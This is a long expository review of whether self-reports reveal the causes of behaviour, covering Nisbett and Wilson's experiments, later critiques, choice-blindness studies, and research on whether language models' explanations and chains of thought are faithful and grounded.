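# Self-report as evidence of the reasons behind behaviour

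## What a person or system claims when it explains its own behaviour

A self-report is anything a person or system says about itself when asked, whether as a rating on a scale or in words. Many self-reports are causal reports, which state what made someone act, choose, judge or feel as they did. Social scientists have long collected them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) listed studies in which researchers had asked people why they liked a political candidate or a detergent, why they had married or divorced, and why they had failed to use a contraceptive. People now ask the same sort of question of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers studying people or models want to know whether a causal report is accurate, meaning that it names the real cause, and whether it is grounded, meaning that the process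 it describes also produced the report.

Suppose someone has just rented a flat, and a friend asks why she chose it. She answers, "It's ten minutes from work." She could be making any of four claims: that she thought about the commute at the viewing, that she generally values a short commute when choosing a flat, that the short commute caused her choice, or that a longer commute would have changed it.

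Someone who explains a choice can be right about what she considered and valued but wrong about what caused it. Suppose a woman says she chose a flat for its short commute. She did think about the commute, and she does value a short one, but she took the flat largely because it was the last of six she saw that day, and the commute didn't cause her choice. Even if the commute had caused it, a longer one might not have changed her mind, because the big kitchen might have been enough by itself for her to take the flat even an hour from work. Experimenters can usually test only whether a feature would have changed the choice, by varying that feature and watching what people do. Inferring the cause of one person's choice from the results takes a further argument.

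### Reasons and causes

Some answers to "why?" justify an action without trying to identify its cause. If a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks that will reduce child obesity, that effect counts in the tax's favour whether or not the minister cares about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) calls such a consideration a normative reason, and calls the consideration in light of which someone acts a motivating reason. One fact can be both. But the entry also describes a corrupt minister who introduces the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she cites the obesity figures when asked about the tax, she justifies it but doesn't explain why she introduced it.

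The entry adds a third category, explanatory reasons, and illustrates it with Othello. He kills Desdemona in light of her supposed infidelity. She is faithful, so the fact that he believes she is unfaithful explains the killing, not any actual infidelity. This category matters for causal reports because many influences on behaviour are never considerations for the person. The tenant did not count "this is the last flat of the day" in the flat's favour, but it could still explain her choice.

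*Some thinking about measurement in psychology* (Maastricht University Press) recounts a similar distinction that the Dutch psychologist Johannes Linschoten drew in 1964. He used *motivatie* for the complex of factors that drives and directs behaviour, and *motief* for the justification or pretext that a person gives for it. The chapter's heading for this, "Reasons are not causes", overstates the distinction, since the reason someone gives can also be the cause. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason a person acts on is one that causes the action. Suppose I hoover early in the morning and accept two reasons for doing so: I have no time later, and the noise will annoy my inconsiderate neighbour. I might act on only one of them, and on Davidson's view that is the one that caused me to hoover. Most philosophers have since dropped his further view that motivating reasons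 are mental states, but the puzzle doesn't depend on it, because a person can have a good reason to act, know that she has it, and act, but not for that reason.

### Content and process

Nisbett and Wilson distinguish the content of a person's mind from the process that produced it. Content includes her own history, what she is attending to and what she senses right now, all of which she knows, and her emotions, evaluations and plans, which she knows better than an observer does. Nisbett and Wilson illustrate the distinction with an example from the psychologist George Miller. Someone asked for his mother's maiden name recalls it at once, but if asked how he came up with it, he can usually say only that it just came to him. One acquaintance of theirs tried to explain further, saying he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was also his mother's maiden name. But that is an intermediate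 result, and how the uncle's name came to him remains just as obscure.

So the tenant may know for certain that she is pleased with the flat and have no idea why. Her certainty about the feeling can easily make her certain of her explanation for it. The distinction between knowing a feeling and knowing its cause holds even if Nisbett and Wilson are wrong that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses. Their thesis rests on experiments that need separate treatment.

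Introspection, in the broad sense that most of these experiments need, is access to one's own mental states or processes that does not rely on observing one's behaviour or applying general theories. Philosophers tend to use the word more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), nearly all of them require at least that the process produce judgements only about one's own mind, and only about what is happening in it now or was happening a moment ago. Under that last condition, the tenant can at best remember last week's choice, because it is too far in the past for her to introspect on.

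*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that the sceptics wrongly treat the causes of a decision process, rather than the process itself, as the target of introspection, and that they confuse introspection with reasoning and looking back. This may well be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't much help the friend who wanted to know why she took the flat, because that friend was asking about a cause.

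### Where an answer can come from

If the tenant says "the commute", she could have got there in at least four ways. She might have direct access, so that the deciding process is simply open to her. She might remember conscious steps: she worked out the travel time during the viewing and recalls doing it. (Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon built their model of thinking aloud around reports of steps like these.)

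The tenant might also infer the answer from her own behaviour, for example by noticing that every flat on her shortlist was near the office. The social psychologist Daryl Bem described this kind of inference in his self-perception theory (1967, 1972). He argued that people learn their own attitudes partly by noticing what they do and in what circumstances. When their inner signals are weak, he thought, they are in much the same position as an outsider watching them. Someone who keeps driving across town for Thai food might conclude that she likes it.

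Bem and McConnell tested a consequence of this in 1970, in an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe. Participants wrote an essay against their own opinion. People who believe they chose freely to write such an essay typically move towards the position they defended, and these participants did. Bem and McConnell then asked them what their opinion had been a week earlier. A control group remembered correctly, but the essay writers said they had held their new opinion all along. The result is consistent with people inferring their attitudes from their recent behaviour, but it directly shows only that the participants' attitudes changed without their noticing.

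In a 1967 study, Valins and Ray showed pictures of snakes to people who feared them, while playing a sound that was supposedly their own heartbeat and that stayed calm when the snakes appeared. These participants later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sound wasn't their heartbeat. But when they were asked directly how frightened they were of snakes, their answers gave no sign that they had concluded anything from the sound. If they did infer that they were brave, the inference changed their behaviour without changing their self-reports.

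The remaining source is general theory about why people act. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, thought of the obvious answer, and quickly checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. Someone explaining their choice of flat could likewise rely on common knowledge about why people choose flats.

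Suppose that the commute really did decide the tenant's choice. Her report is then accurate whichever of the four routes produced it. A report is accurate when the cause it gives matches the cause that behaviour reveals, which papers on language models call faithfulness. Now suppose that the kitchen had decided the choice instead. She would have said "the kitchen" if she had direct access, and probably also if she relied on memory, provided that the kitchen had swayed her consciously. If she relied on general theory, she would still have said "the commute", because people generally like to live near work. Her theory-based answer was therefore not grounded even when the commute did decide her choice, and was accurate only by luck or because the theory is good and she is a typical tenant.

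A person may explain her choices by inferring her reasons from her own past behaviour. If she chose in a different way, her behaviour would show a different pattern over enough choices, and she would give a different explanation. Her explanation therefore depends on the process behind her choices, but anyone who had watched her for long enough could make the same inference. Whether to call such an explanation grounded is partly a matter of definition, which researchers on language models have had to settle explicitly.

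Nisbett and Wilson propose that a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation. This comparison group, called an observer control, tests for privileged access, which is knowledge of oneself that an equally informed outsider could not reach. If the observers do equally well, there is no evidence of introspection, but it may still have taken place. A tenant may know from her own deliberation that she chose a flat for its commute, while her friend only guesses it. Greater accuracy than the observers doesn't prove introspection either. A man who knows that he loathes being slapped on the back by strangers can explain his bad mood better than an onlooker can, but he needs only a fact about his past to do so.

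All of this assumes that people say what they believe, but the corrupt minister knows about her husband's company and talks about children's health instead. The tenant who took the last flat of the day and says she chose it for the commute is sincere. Her explanation is a confabulation, made up to fit the behaviour rather than drawn from its real cause. The two can look identical from outside, since each gives a respectable reason that did not cause the behaviour. Anonymity or a reward for candour might get the truth out of the minister, but the tenant has no truer answer to give.

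### Introspection as a method

Scientific psychology began in the nineteenth century with introspection as its main instrument. Wilhelm Wundt in Germany and Edward Titchener in the United States did not trust untrained observers. Wundt reportedly disregarded observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials, and Titchener wrote a 1,600-page training manual. They also faced the philosopher Auguste Comte's old objection that a thinker cannot split in two, with one half reasoning while the other watches. William James answered that a thinker can look back immediately afterwards. He also warned that reporting sadness is a different state from the sadness being reported. A Maastricht University Press publication concludes from this warning that introspection is an invalid method, but James himself thought psychologists had to rely on it "first and foremost and always", as quoted in the Stanford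 Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The method failed because it produced disagreements that nobody could resolve. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, gives the standard example: psychologists argued over whether thought can occur without imagery, and their only evidence was observers' conflicting introspective reports.

In the 1910s, behaviourists such as John Watson rejected introspection and confined psychology to stimuli and responses. The cognitive psychologists who displaced them studied the mind again but mostly still distrusted introspection. Verbal reports returned gradually, through Ericsson and Simon's work on thinking aloud in the 1980s and through studies in which people note what was in their minds just before a randomly timed beep. Sackur dates introspection's return as a legitimate field of inquiry to the early 2000s, while the Stanford entry stresses that psychologists never wholly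 gave it up. Researchers now treat a report as data to explain, and where it conflicts with the best model built from behaviour and brain measurements, they side with the model. The old introspection laboratories mostly studied sensations, such as how much brighter a light must be before it looks brighter, so their collapse is little evidence of whether people know why they rent flats.

### Language models

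A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. To answer a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The intermediate values in this computation are called activations. In a later stage called post-training, developers adjust the model using rewards and examples of good answers. The training text is full of people explaining themselves, so a model can produce a fluent report of what caused its behaviour whether or not the report corresponds to anything inside it.

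Many current models write out a chain of thought before the final answer. Each token feeds into the computation of the next, so these written steps can change the answer. An explanation that a user requests afterwards cannot change it, because the model has already answered. That explanation may draw on activations from earlier in the conversation, but it may equally be a plausible story built from the visible text. The chain of thought is roughly like the notes the tenant made while choosing, and the later explanation is like what she told her friend. The chain of thought can also mislead, because much of the network's computation for each token never appears as words, and the network may have nearly settled on an answer before it writes the first step.

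Researchers can intervene on a model's activations, and this has led them to sharper definitions than psychologists usually needed. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, separates accuracy from grounding, much as the flat example does. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard type of network for such systems, only because it was trained to say so. A grounded description must change if the internal state changes. Lindsey also requires internality, meaning that the state's influence on the description must not pass through text the model has already produced. This rules out self-perception, in which a model reads its own odd replies and concludes that something is wrong with it. A further condition, which Lindsey's experiments test only indirectly, is that the model must register the state as its own before putting it into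 words. If an experimenter pushes a model towards the word "love", the model may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without recognising anything about its own state.

Other papers use similar criteria. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires a causal chain from the reported state to the report. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, call it a "causal bypass" when a report relies on signals that correlate with its subject but have no causal connection to it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reserves the word introspection for reports that are both faithful and grounded, and treats an immediate cause shared by the report and the behaviour as evidence of grounding. A shared cause is a somewhat weaker link. A stored preference for short commutes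 could influence both a choice of flat and a statement about what one looks for in flats. The statement would then be well founded as a description of the preference, but it would not show whether the preference decided this particular choice.

The difference between people who can't explain their behaviour and people who won't has a rough parallel in models, even if we don't assume that models have motives. Lindsey found that some older Claude models tended not to take part in introspective exercises, and that variants whose post-training discouraged refusals did better on them. A model's poor self-report can therefore reflect how its developers trained it to respond, even when the network contains the information needed to answer.

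## Experiments that plant a cause and then ask people to name it

An experimenter can estimate how a longer commute affects people's willingness to take a flat by comparing two groups, even though she can't rerun any one person's decision. Suppose she describes a flat to two hundred people, telling half of them, chosen at random, that it is ten minutes from their work and the other half that it is forty. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in taste, budget and patience, so if seventy people in the ten-minute group would take the flat and only forty in the other group would, the commute almost certainly made the difference. She then asks everyone whether the commute affected their decision and compares their answers with the effect she measured. People may wrongly deny a factor that mattered or credit one that didn't.

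Nisbett and Wilson rest much of their case against introspection on experiments of this kind, starting with work that social psychologists had done for other purposes. In a 1966 experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, people took electric shocks of steadily increasing strength. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill, which the experimenters said would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach. Shocks usually cause the same symptoms, so the experimenters expected these people to blame the pill and tolerate stronger shocks. They tolerated four times as much amperage as people who could blame only the shocks. When the experimenter asked one of them why, he typically said something like he used to build radios as a boy and maybe got used to shocks. Only 3 of the 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the experimenter explained the hypothesis, the rest typically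 found it interesting and thought it probably applied to many people, but not to them.

But an experimenter has tricked these people, and they may make mistakes they wouldn't make in daily life. Nisbett and Wilson therefore ran a series of small studies on routine judgements, and few of the studies involved any deception. They made sure the subjects knew about both the factor and their own response, so that the subjects could miss only the link between the two.

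### Missed causes and false ones

In one study, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs. Later they had to name, among other things, a detergent. Students who had memorised "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide", and across eight such cues, memorising the related pairs raised the average share of students giving the target word from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs. Yet when asked why they had given an answer, the students almost never mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly whether the pairs might have had an effect, about a third said that they probably had. The students' apparent awareness thus depended heavily on how the experimenters asked. Ben Newell and David Shanks later proposed criteria to address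 this problem, among others.

The best-known study came about by accident, when Nisbett and Wilson were trying, unsuccessfully, to influence shoppers with the smell of garments. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but no one mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about position, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer was mad.

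Other subjects made the opposite mistake, naming a cause that had little or no effect. The experimenters gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. Some read it whole, and others read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, without a physical description of the baby, or without either. The students then rated its emotional impact on a seven-point scale, and neither deletion changed the average by as much as a tenth of a point. But 86% of those who had read about the crib said the description had increased the impact.

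In a similar study, 90 students watched a documentary, some while a power saw ran in the hall and others with the projector out of focus. Neither disturbance had a detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27% of those who watched the blurred film said the same about the focus, and Nisbett and Wilson call this second set of reports the only reasonably accurate one in the series.

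People can also get a cause backwards. For a study published separately as *The Halo Effect* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson filmed two interviews with a college teacher with a European accent, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version mostly found his looks, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The students who disliked him denied that their dislike had affected their view of his accent, and said instead that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

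An older experiment, by Norman Maier in 1931, comes closer to showing the cause at work in an individual. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. The person typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, people said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

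Even that third may not have been remembering what helped them. Maier had found that twirling a weight on a cord was useless as a hint. When he showed this to some people before giving them the real hint, all of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the moving cord had helped. This result is hard to explain if people can tell what helped them, but it comes from a single kind of puzzle, and Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words.

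The psychologists also acknowledge that they chose situations largely because they expected subjects to be wrong about them. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong about their reasons in general. But they add that most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected not to matter did. On the whole, they predicted the effects no more accurately than their subjects reported them. This weakens the charge of biased selection a little. It also suggests that the psychologists were guessing from what seemed reasonable, as they accuse their subjects of doing.

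### Judging which causes are plausible

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a response by judging whether a factor is the sort of thing that would produce it, not by remembering how they arrived at it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described a similar shortcut in judgements of probability, in which people decide how likely a man is to be a librarian by how well he matches their picture of librarians, and ignore how few librarians there are. Sheerness likewise matches most people's picture of why someone would like a pair of stockings, but a place at the end of the table doesn't. A distracting noise seems a good reason to dislike a film, whether or not it made anyone dislike the film they were shown.

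These causal theories can come from explicit rules, as when a card player says he played a trump because he had no cards in the suit. They can also come from common assumptions in a culture or from someone's own experience, like that of a golfer who has noticed that he is grouchy after a bad round. When none of these helps, people may link a factor to a response because the two have similar associations. The theories needn't be false, since someone may correctly believe that noise spoils films but apply that belief to a film that noise didn't spoil.

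On this account, people should identify the real cause when it comes easily to mind, seems plausible, and there are few other plausible causes that had no effect. If a stranger hits you, you will know why you dislike him. People should be bad at recognising the influence of the order in which they see things, of events that failed to happen (such as an acquaintance never saying anything friendly), and of small causes with large effects. The insomniacs Storms and Nisbett interviewed in 1970 tended to blame stress or even neurosis and to overlook an overheated bedroom or a cigarette just before bed.

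The theory also has to account for experiments in which people did name the cause. In a popular 1950s design, subjects said whatever words came to mind while the experimenter murmured "uh huh" after, say, every plural noun, and they began to produce more plural nouns. Early investigators thought the subjects hadn't noticed the connection, but later ones questioned them at length and concluded that everyone who had learned it was aware of it. (The questions themselves may have suggested it.) Nisbett and Wilson reply that the subjects had almost nothing else in the room to name as the cause. They cite a 1969 study by Rosenfeld and Baer in which the subject believed he was the experimenter, while the person he thought he was testing secretly reinforced him. He showed no awareness of the link, even under extensive questioning. That fits the plausibility theory, but the subject may equally have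 been too busy running his supposed experiment to notice.

If people explain their behaviour with theories that everyone shares, someone who wasn't there should be able to explain it as well as they do. Bibb Latané and John Darley had already found something like this in their work on bystanders. People are less likely to help a stranger in distress the more witnesses there are, but the bystanders insisted, however Latané and Darley put the question, that the others had not influenced them. People who only heard the experiments described also predicted that the number of witnesses would make no difference. In the Updike study, readers who had never seen the deleted passages expected them to have almost exactly the effects that other readers wrongly reported.

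The observer control comes from Nisbett and Wilson. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson et al. (2006) credit them with giving later researchers an explicit framework for testing introspective reports, and with taking on a task most researchers would avoid by offering a full theory of where the reports come from. In their own experiments, Johansson et al. secretly swap the option that someone chose. The fullest early use of Nisbett and Wilson's framework was an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows.

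Nisbett and Bellows gave women a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five things independently so that they could measure the effect of each: whether the file described her as physically attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether it said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether it mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then rated how each factor had affected each judgement. Observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was quite attractive.

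Nisbett and Wilson expected readers to be accurate only about intelligence, because everyone has clear ideas about what makes someone look intelligent. They had picked the other combinations because earlier research had found surprising effects. For example, people tend to give better ratings to someone they expect to meet. For each judgement, Nisbett and Wilson report how closely the readers' average ratings of the five factors correlated with the true effects and with the observers' guesses. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern, and 0 no relation.

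| Judgement | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The observers' guesses about intelligence correlated .98 with the true effects, at least as well as the readers' did. On the other judgements, the observers did about as badly as the readers. This similarity is the more impressive result because it held whether the readers were right or wrong. If the readers were introspecting, it is difficult to see why they would make the same mistakes as observers who had no judgement of their own to introspect on.

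But each of these correlations compares only five pairs of numbers, one for each factor. By the usual approximation, a correlation of −.31 across five pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.94 to .79. The figures for liking, sympathy and flexibility are therefore far too imprecise to show "no accuracy at all".

Averaging can also hide accurate self-reports. Suppose that the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more, because she seemed human, and half like her less, because she seemed careless, and that every reader correctly reported the direction of the effect on her. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, and the analysis would miss what these women knew about themselves that an observer didn't. In their 1978 reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller objected that several of the studies by Nisbett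 and his associates used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data and concluded that it clearly showed that subjects had access to their mental processes.

### From a group's behaviour to one person's reason

Experiments of this design measure a cue's average effect, so they can't show which people it influenced. For example, 100 students might memorise the word pair "ocean–moon" while 100 others don't. When asked to name a detergent, ten of those without the cue say "Tide", and twenty of those with it do. The cue seems to have added ten answers. The other ten cued students who said "Tide" would have said it anyway, perhaps because their mothers use it, and they are right to say that the cue made no difference. If all twenty deny that it did, ten of them are wrong, but the data don't show which ten.

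Nisbett and Wilson tried to allow for this difficulty with what they called an awareness ratio. They divided the number of people who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the cue had influenced, which is the number of target answers with the cue minus the number without it. If seven of the twenty students in the example credit the cue, the ratio is seven out of ten, or 70%, rather than 35%. For the eight real target words, the ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. Nobody reported an influence for some words, and for at least one word, about 24 people reported an influence for every ten whose answers had probably changed.

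A spread this wide suggests that people's reports had little to do with the cue's effect. But a ratio near 100% would not have shown that the reports were right, because the ratio compares only the number of people who credited the cue with the number it influenced. For example, ten students could say the cue influenced them when it had influenced ten others.

The subtraction also assumes that the cue discouraged nobody from saying "Tide". Suppose it led fifteen students to say "Tide" who otherwise wouldn't have, while five who would have said it noticed the hint and avoided the obvious answer. The totals would still be twenty and ten, but the cue would have changed twenty answers, and fifteen of the twenty students who said "Tide" would have done so because of it. The difference between the groups is only the minimum number of people whose answers the cue could have changed. Some who would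 have said "Tide" anyway may also have said it this time because of "ocean–moon", as with the tenant whose big kitchen would have been enough by itself.

The same reasoning applies to the stockings. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, cites a later paper by Wilson and Nisbett for the shares choosing each pair, which were 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right. With 52 shoppers, that is 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If position had no influence, each pair should have attracted about 13, so the two pairs on the right drew 11 more choices than expected. Position must therefore have changed at least 11 choices, roughly one in five, but the other 41 could have been the same without it. Even if all 52 shoppers denied that position had affected them, as many as 41 of them could have been right.

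At most forty-one shoppers were unaffected by position, and the real number could be far lower. Position might have swayed nearly everyone, drawing some shoppers to the left and more to the right. But even though the right-most pair did best and everyone denied that position mattered, it doesn't follow that everyone was wrong. A shopper could also be right that position didn't affect her and still be wrong about her reason. If she says she chose her pair because it was sheerer than the others, she is mistaken, because all four were identical.

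The pill experiment holds up better under this analysis. If the pill affected only the three people who admitted to blaming it, and the other nine took the ordinary amount of shock, those three must have averaged thirteen times the ordinary amount for all twelve to average four times. That seems unlikely, so some of the nine who denied blaming the pill were probably wrong, at least if they meant that it had made no difference.

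If the description of the messy crib had no average effect on how powerful readers found the Updike passage, the 86% who said it made the passage more powerful could all be right only if it made the passage less powerful for the other 14%, by about six times as much per person. This seems unlikely. The readers could more easily be right if the effect was real but small. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which would be ordinary for a seven-point scale, a comparison of two groups of 76 readers could not rule out a true effect of about half a point.

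### Repeating the experiments

Wilson and Nisbett (1978) give the stocking shares in their later paper, *The Accuracy of Verbal Reports About the Effects of Stimuli on Evaluations and Behavior*. The paper reports four experiments in which subjects denied the influence of factors that had substantial effects and reported substantial effects for factors that had little or none. It covers the stocking study again, so its evidence overlaps with that of the 1977 article and is not an independent repetition of that work.

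Other researchers have mostly tested whether position affects choices at all. In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues looked for the preference for the right-most item because philosophers had used it in a debate over how people understand each other's minds. Nakajima and colleagues describe the results as mixed. They also cite a study by Arie Kruglanski and colleagues in which passers-by favoured the right-most athletic socks only when they were short of time. Nicholas Christenfeld found that shoppers in Californian supermarkets preferred the middle. When a product stood in three rows, they took 52% of items from the middle row.

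Nakajima and colleagues found a right-side preference in Japan. At a university cafeteria with three bins of identical chopsticks, diners took an estimated 129 pairs from the right-hand bin for every 66 from the left. The preference was much weaker in supermarkets. Where items were arranged in three rows, shoppers took about 36% from the right-hand row and 30% from the left.

They suspect the reason is mostly that people reach with their right hand. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima and two other colleagues had put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each shopper, on a pretext, so that the shopper would use the other. Right-hand users took 62% of their items from the right-most row, and left-hand users took 63% from the left-most. This result may not carry over to the stockings, because the shoppers in that study had to judge quality and announce a choice. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that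 those shoppers had kept "shopping around" and so favoured whatever they saw last.

Position can clearly affect choices, but the direction and size of the effect depend on the setting. The field studies provide no evidence about whether people know this, because Nakajima and colleagues counted what diners and shoppers had taken and didn't ask any of them why. And if the real influence is the hand someone uses or the order in which she looks, then "Did the position of the stockings affect you?" was not quite the right question to ask.

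### The argument over the conclusion

Smith and Miller also raise an objection that replication could not settle. They argue that Nisbett and Wilson's position, as stated, is unfalsifiable, because it treats wrong answers as evidence against introspection and attributes right answers to a causal theory that happened to be correct. The observer control was meant to prevent this, since the theory would be in trouble if subjects were consistently more accurate than observers. But Nisbett and Wilson also allow that someone can be more accurate than observers just by knowing private facts, like the man who loathes being slapped on the back. Ruling that out would require giving observers the same facts, which is very hard to do. Adam Morris and colleagues' later studies of choice, which also used observers, face the same difficulty.

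Smith and Miller also object that Nisbett and Wilson define causality as something their subjects can't observe. In these experiments a factor's effect is a difference between two groups, and each subject has been in only one of them. A reader of the Updike passage knows how she felt with the crib in it, but however good her access to her own mind, she can only estimate how she would have felt without it. This objection seems right, and it limits what the experiments can show. It does little, though, to support using causal reports as evidence, because answering "Did this affect you?" requires the same estimate.

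Smith and Miller are also suspicious of Nisbett and Wilson's motive. The pill and insomnia studies belong to attribution theory, which holds that people's conclusions about the causes of their feelings change their behaviour. Subjects' behaviour changed as predicted, but their own accounts showed no sign of such conclusions. This looks bad for attribution theory unless people can't report these conclusions, as Nisbett and Wilson claimed. Perhaps the subjects who said they had never thought about the pill were telling the truth, and the theory was wrong. Nisbett and Wilson anticipated this objection. They say that whatever the subjects were thinking, something about the pill or the instructions produced the difference, and the subjects didn't mention it. That is a fair defence of the claim that people miss causes, but it doesn't establish that the subjects made an inference without noticing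 it.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, call the review of earlier research selective and incomplete, and argue that the new data could be explained by demand characteristics, which are cues in an experiment from which people can infer what the experimenter wants or expects. If someone shows you a vivid paragraph and asks how it affected the story's impact, you may well assume that it did. Nisbett and Wilson admit this possibility for the passage and noise studies, and also that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner think the comparison with observers is confounded too. An observer who reads a description of the experiment can pick up the same cues as a subject, so the two may agree because both have guessed what the experimenter expects. Their agreement would then be little evidence of whether the subject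 could have given a better answer. Demand characteristics less easily explain the decoy result in Maier's experiment, because people there had two hints to choose from and passed over the one that worked.

The most recent defence of the shoppers, *Telling Just What We Know*, distinguishes a decision process from the causes of that process. Perhaps the last pair felt sheerer to a shopper because of its position, and she chose it because it felt sheerer. The original study can't rule this out, because nobody recorded how each pair felt to each shopper. If so, she was right about her experience and her reason for choosing, but wrong to deny that position had affected her. Her answer would therefore mislead a shop that used it to decide how to arrange its shelves.

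Nisbett and Wilson claimed that whatever access people have to their mental processes isn't enough for them to answer accurately when asked seconds or minutes later. They didn't claim to have shown that people could never be accurate, and they mention that they had not tried interrupting people in the middle of a process or coaching them to attend to it. Smith and Miller recommended that researchers study when people have access instead of asking whether they do.

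In his 2002 book *Strangers to Ourselves*, Wilson accepted that people have privileged access to the causes of responses that their conscious thinking produces, and that the 1977 argument was wrong about those cases. He continued to hold that people must infer the causes of all their other responses. The experiments with stockings and detergents were unlikely to settle how much ordinary behaviour falls into each category, because hardly anyone deliberates about those products.

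## Reasons given for choices people did not make

The experiment with identical stockings couldn't show which shoppers were wrong, because any one of them might have been right that position hadn't affected her choice. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and other cognitive scientists at Lund University in Sweden avoided this problem by asking people to explain choices they had never made. Suppose you choose a photograph of a blonde woman, the experimenter secretly hands you one of a dark-haired woman instead, and you say you chose her for her dark hair. Dark hair can't be the reason for your choice, because the woman you chose was blonde. The experimenter therefore knows that your explanation is false without comparing groups of people.

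### The card trick

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive. Each person judged fifteen pairs and gave reasons for six choices, and the experimenter swapped the faces in three of those six. To make a swap, he held up two cards, each with a card showing the other face hidden behind it. After the participant pointed to one, he laid the cards face down and slid the card hidden behind the chosen one across the table, covering the chosen card with his sleeve. The participant picked up the face he or she had not chosen and immediately explained the choice.

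Excluding two people who saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, there were 354 swaps. Participants noticed only 46 of them (13%) at the time. Afterwards an interviewer asked increasingly pointed questions, then described the trick and asked anyone who now claimed to have noticed something to pick out the suspect photographs. Counting these late detections, participants caught at most 26% of the swaps. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had swapped the pictures. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

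Some participants may have noticed the swap and politely kept quiet, but that 84% makes it unlikely that many did. More plausibly, they could have caught the swap but had no reason to look for one. Johansson and colleagues concede that participants would probably have detected more swaps if asked on the spot to pick out their original choice, and they have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps at once if told to watch for them. So someone who misses a swap may still remember the face she chose.

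A participant's explanation may also draw on her memory of the face she really chose. Raters sorted the reasons by whether they fitted only one of the two faces, and a reason counted as specific to a face only if all the raters agreed. Some participants named a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others named one that only their original choice had. One praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn, so she must have been thinking of the woman she had really picked. But many said something like "she has a nice face", which could apply to either. Even someone who says "I liked her eyes" while holding the wrong photograph might be describing the eyes of the woman she chose. The design therefore proves confabulation only for participants who named a feature unique to the swapped-in face.

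### Comparing the reasons

If people invent their reasons after a swap but remember them when there was no swap, the two sets of reasons should sound different. In the 2005 study, raters who didn't know which reasons followed a swap found them just as emotional, detailed and confident as the ordinary ones. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those reports.

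Johansson et al. examined these reasons more closely in 2006 with a new experiment. Eighty people gave 480 explanations, half of them after a swap. Participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. Removing those trials and a few unusable recordings left 228 explanations for unswapped faces and 163 for swapped ones. Half the participants gave short explanations, averaging about 20 words. The experimenter encouraged the other half to keep talking for up to a minute, and their explanations averaged 97 words.

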